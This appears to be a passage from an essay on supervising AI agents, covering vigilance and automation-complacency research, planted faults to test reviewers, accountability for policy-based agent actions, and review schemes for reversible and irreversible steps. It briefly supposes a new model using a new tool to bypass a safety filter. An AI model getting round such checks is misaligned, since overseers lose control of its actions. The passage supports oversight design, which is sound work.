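In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer move around a dial in small jumps for two hours and tried to report the occasional double jump. The share they caught fell by about ten percentage points from the first half-hour to the second.

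Reliable automation makes the problem worse. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Participants caught about a third of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students with a mostly reliable automated aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students who had only the gauges responded to 97% of the same events.

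These were laboratory tasks with dials and simple simulators, so the percentages may not apply to people who read an agent's logs, though the general pattern probably does. The pattern is also a reason not to have reviewers read every step, since people who approve hundreds of harmless actions get tired of it, as Anthropic found with its coding agent.

Continuous monitoring is also expensive. Watching one agent day and night takes 168 hours a week, which requires more than four full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness. If a policy takes an hour to review, the same staff could review 168 policies a week. Qi and colleagues observe that people increasingly supervise agents intermittently, which raises the question of who is accountable for what happens between checks.

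Managers can measure reviewers' attention by planting faults. If they hide 20 in a month's work and the reviewers catch 14, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. Planted faults might also keep reviewers alert, since participants in the 1993 experiment did better when they had reason to expect failures. Someone must keep a list of the planted faults and remove them before they do harm.

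Blame is harder to assign when nobody approved the particular action. Suppose a bank's agent freezes any account with three unusual payments in a day, and a customer on holiday can't pay for a hotel. If an employee had approved the freeze, the bank could ask her why. Under a policy, the fault might lie with the manager who chose three payments as the threshold, the team that defined "unusual", or the developer whose agent misread a payment, and each can blame the others.

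The bank can reduce this problem by dividing responsibility before the agent starts. One named person could answer for the thresholds, another for the accuracy of the payment data, and a third for whether the agent follows the rule. The agent's log should show which part of the rule each freeze relied on and what the payment data were. If the data were accurate and the agent followed the rule, the person who approved the threshold answers for the result. This may make approvers too cautious, so the bank should also count the frauds a stricter rule would let through or the customers it would inconvenience.

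Approving individual actions can also create false accountability. An employee who clicks "approve" 300 times a day has her name on every freeze but little control over any of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. It may be fairer to hold responsible a manager who had a week to study a rule and the power to reject it than an employee who had four seconds to stop one action.

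### Mixing the two kinds of review

Within one job, reviewers can approve a policy for the reversible work and review the exact steps of the irreversible work. Suppose an agent's job has 400 steps, eight of them irreversible. A reviewer needs two minutes to read an ordinary step, 15 minutes to examine an irreversible one properly and an hour to study the policy. The table compares four schemes for reviewing this job.

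| Scheme | Reviewer's time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 400 steps in advance | 15 hours 4 minutes | Many late steps will change |
| Approve the policy only | 1 hour | Nobody examines the eight irreversible steps |
| Approve the policy, then examine each irreversible step when it is due | 3 hours | Mistakes in reversible steps may go unnoticed |
| The same, plus a random 20 of the reversible steps | 3 hours 40 minutes | Rare mistakes may go unnoticed |

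The random sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects a tenth of the reversible steps, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

The mixed schemes also use trajectories where they are most reliable. A forecast of step 380 is unreliable on the first day, but just before step 380 the reviewer can see the state of the system and needs to predict only a short way ahead. She should still ask what the agent will do if the step goes wrong, since an irreversible action can have several outcomes.

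If the reviewer takes four hours on average to reply, eight separate requests add 32 hours to the job. Arranging the work so that the irreversible steps come up in two groups would cut the wait to eight hours, and postponing those steps where possible would keep more of the job reversible for longer.

The weak point of these schemes is sorting steps into reversible and irreversible. An action can become irreversible simply because time passes. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, a deletion becomes permanent after that, so the policy should call for a review well before the deadline. Many reversible actions can also add up to something permanent. One late delivery needs only an apology, but a hundred may lose a customer for good. The agent therefore shouldn't decide by itself which steps count as reversible, and reviewers should treat doubtful ones as irreversible until someone has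 shown how to undo them.

The mixed scheme also needs a rule for when the planner changes. A new model can follow the same written policy and make very different choices within it. The two Claude versions in peralice's experiment reacted differently to the same added sentence, so rehearsals with the old version may be poor evidence about the new one. A change in the harness, the software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and restarts it after errors, can matter as much. Chen and colleagues describe how the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. An approval should therefore name the version of the model, its instructions, its tools and its harness.

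Reviewers can reuse some of their earlier work when they approve a new model. A separate program that enforces the limits, such as a safety filter, needs no new verification, but reviewers must check that the new model can't use a new tool to bypass it. They should then repeat the rehearsals, compare the results with those of the version they first approved, and start the new model on small jobs.

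If a developer releases an update every month and approval takes a week, the company can keep using the old version during the review. This works only if the developer keeps that version available, so the company should settle this in the contract. A security fix may not be able to wait a week, so the reviewers could agree in advance on a shorter set of tests for such fixes and restrict the agent to reversible work until the full review is complete.
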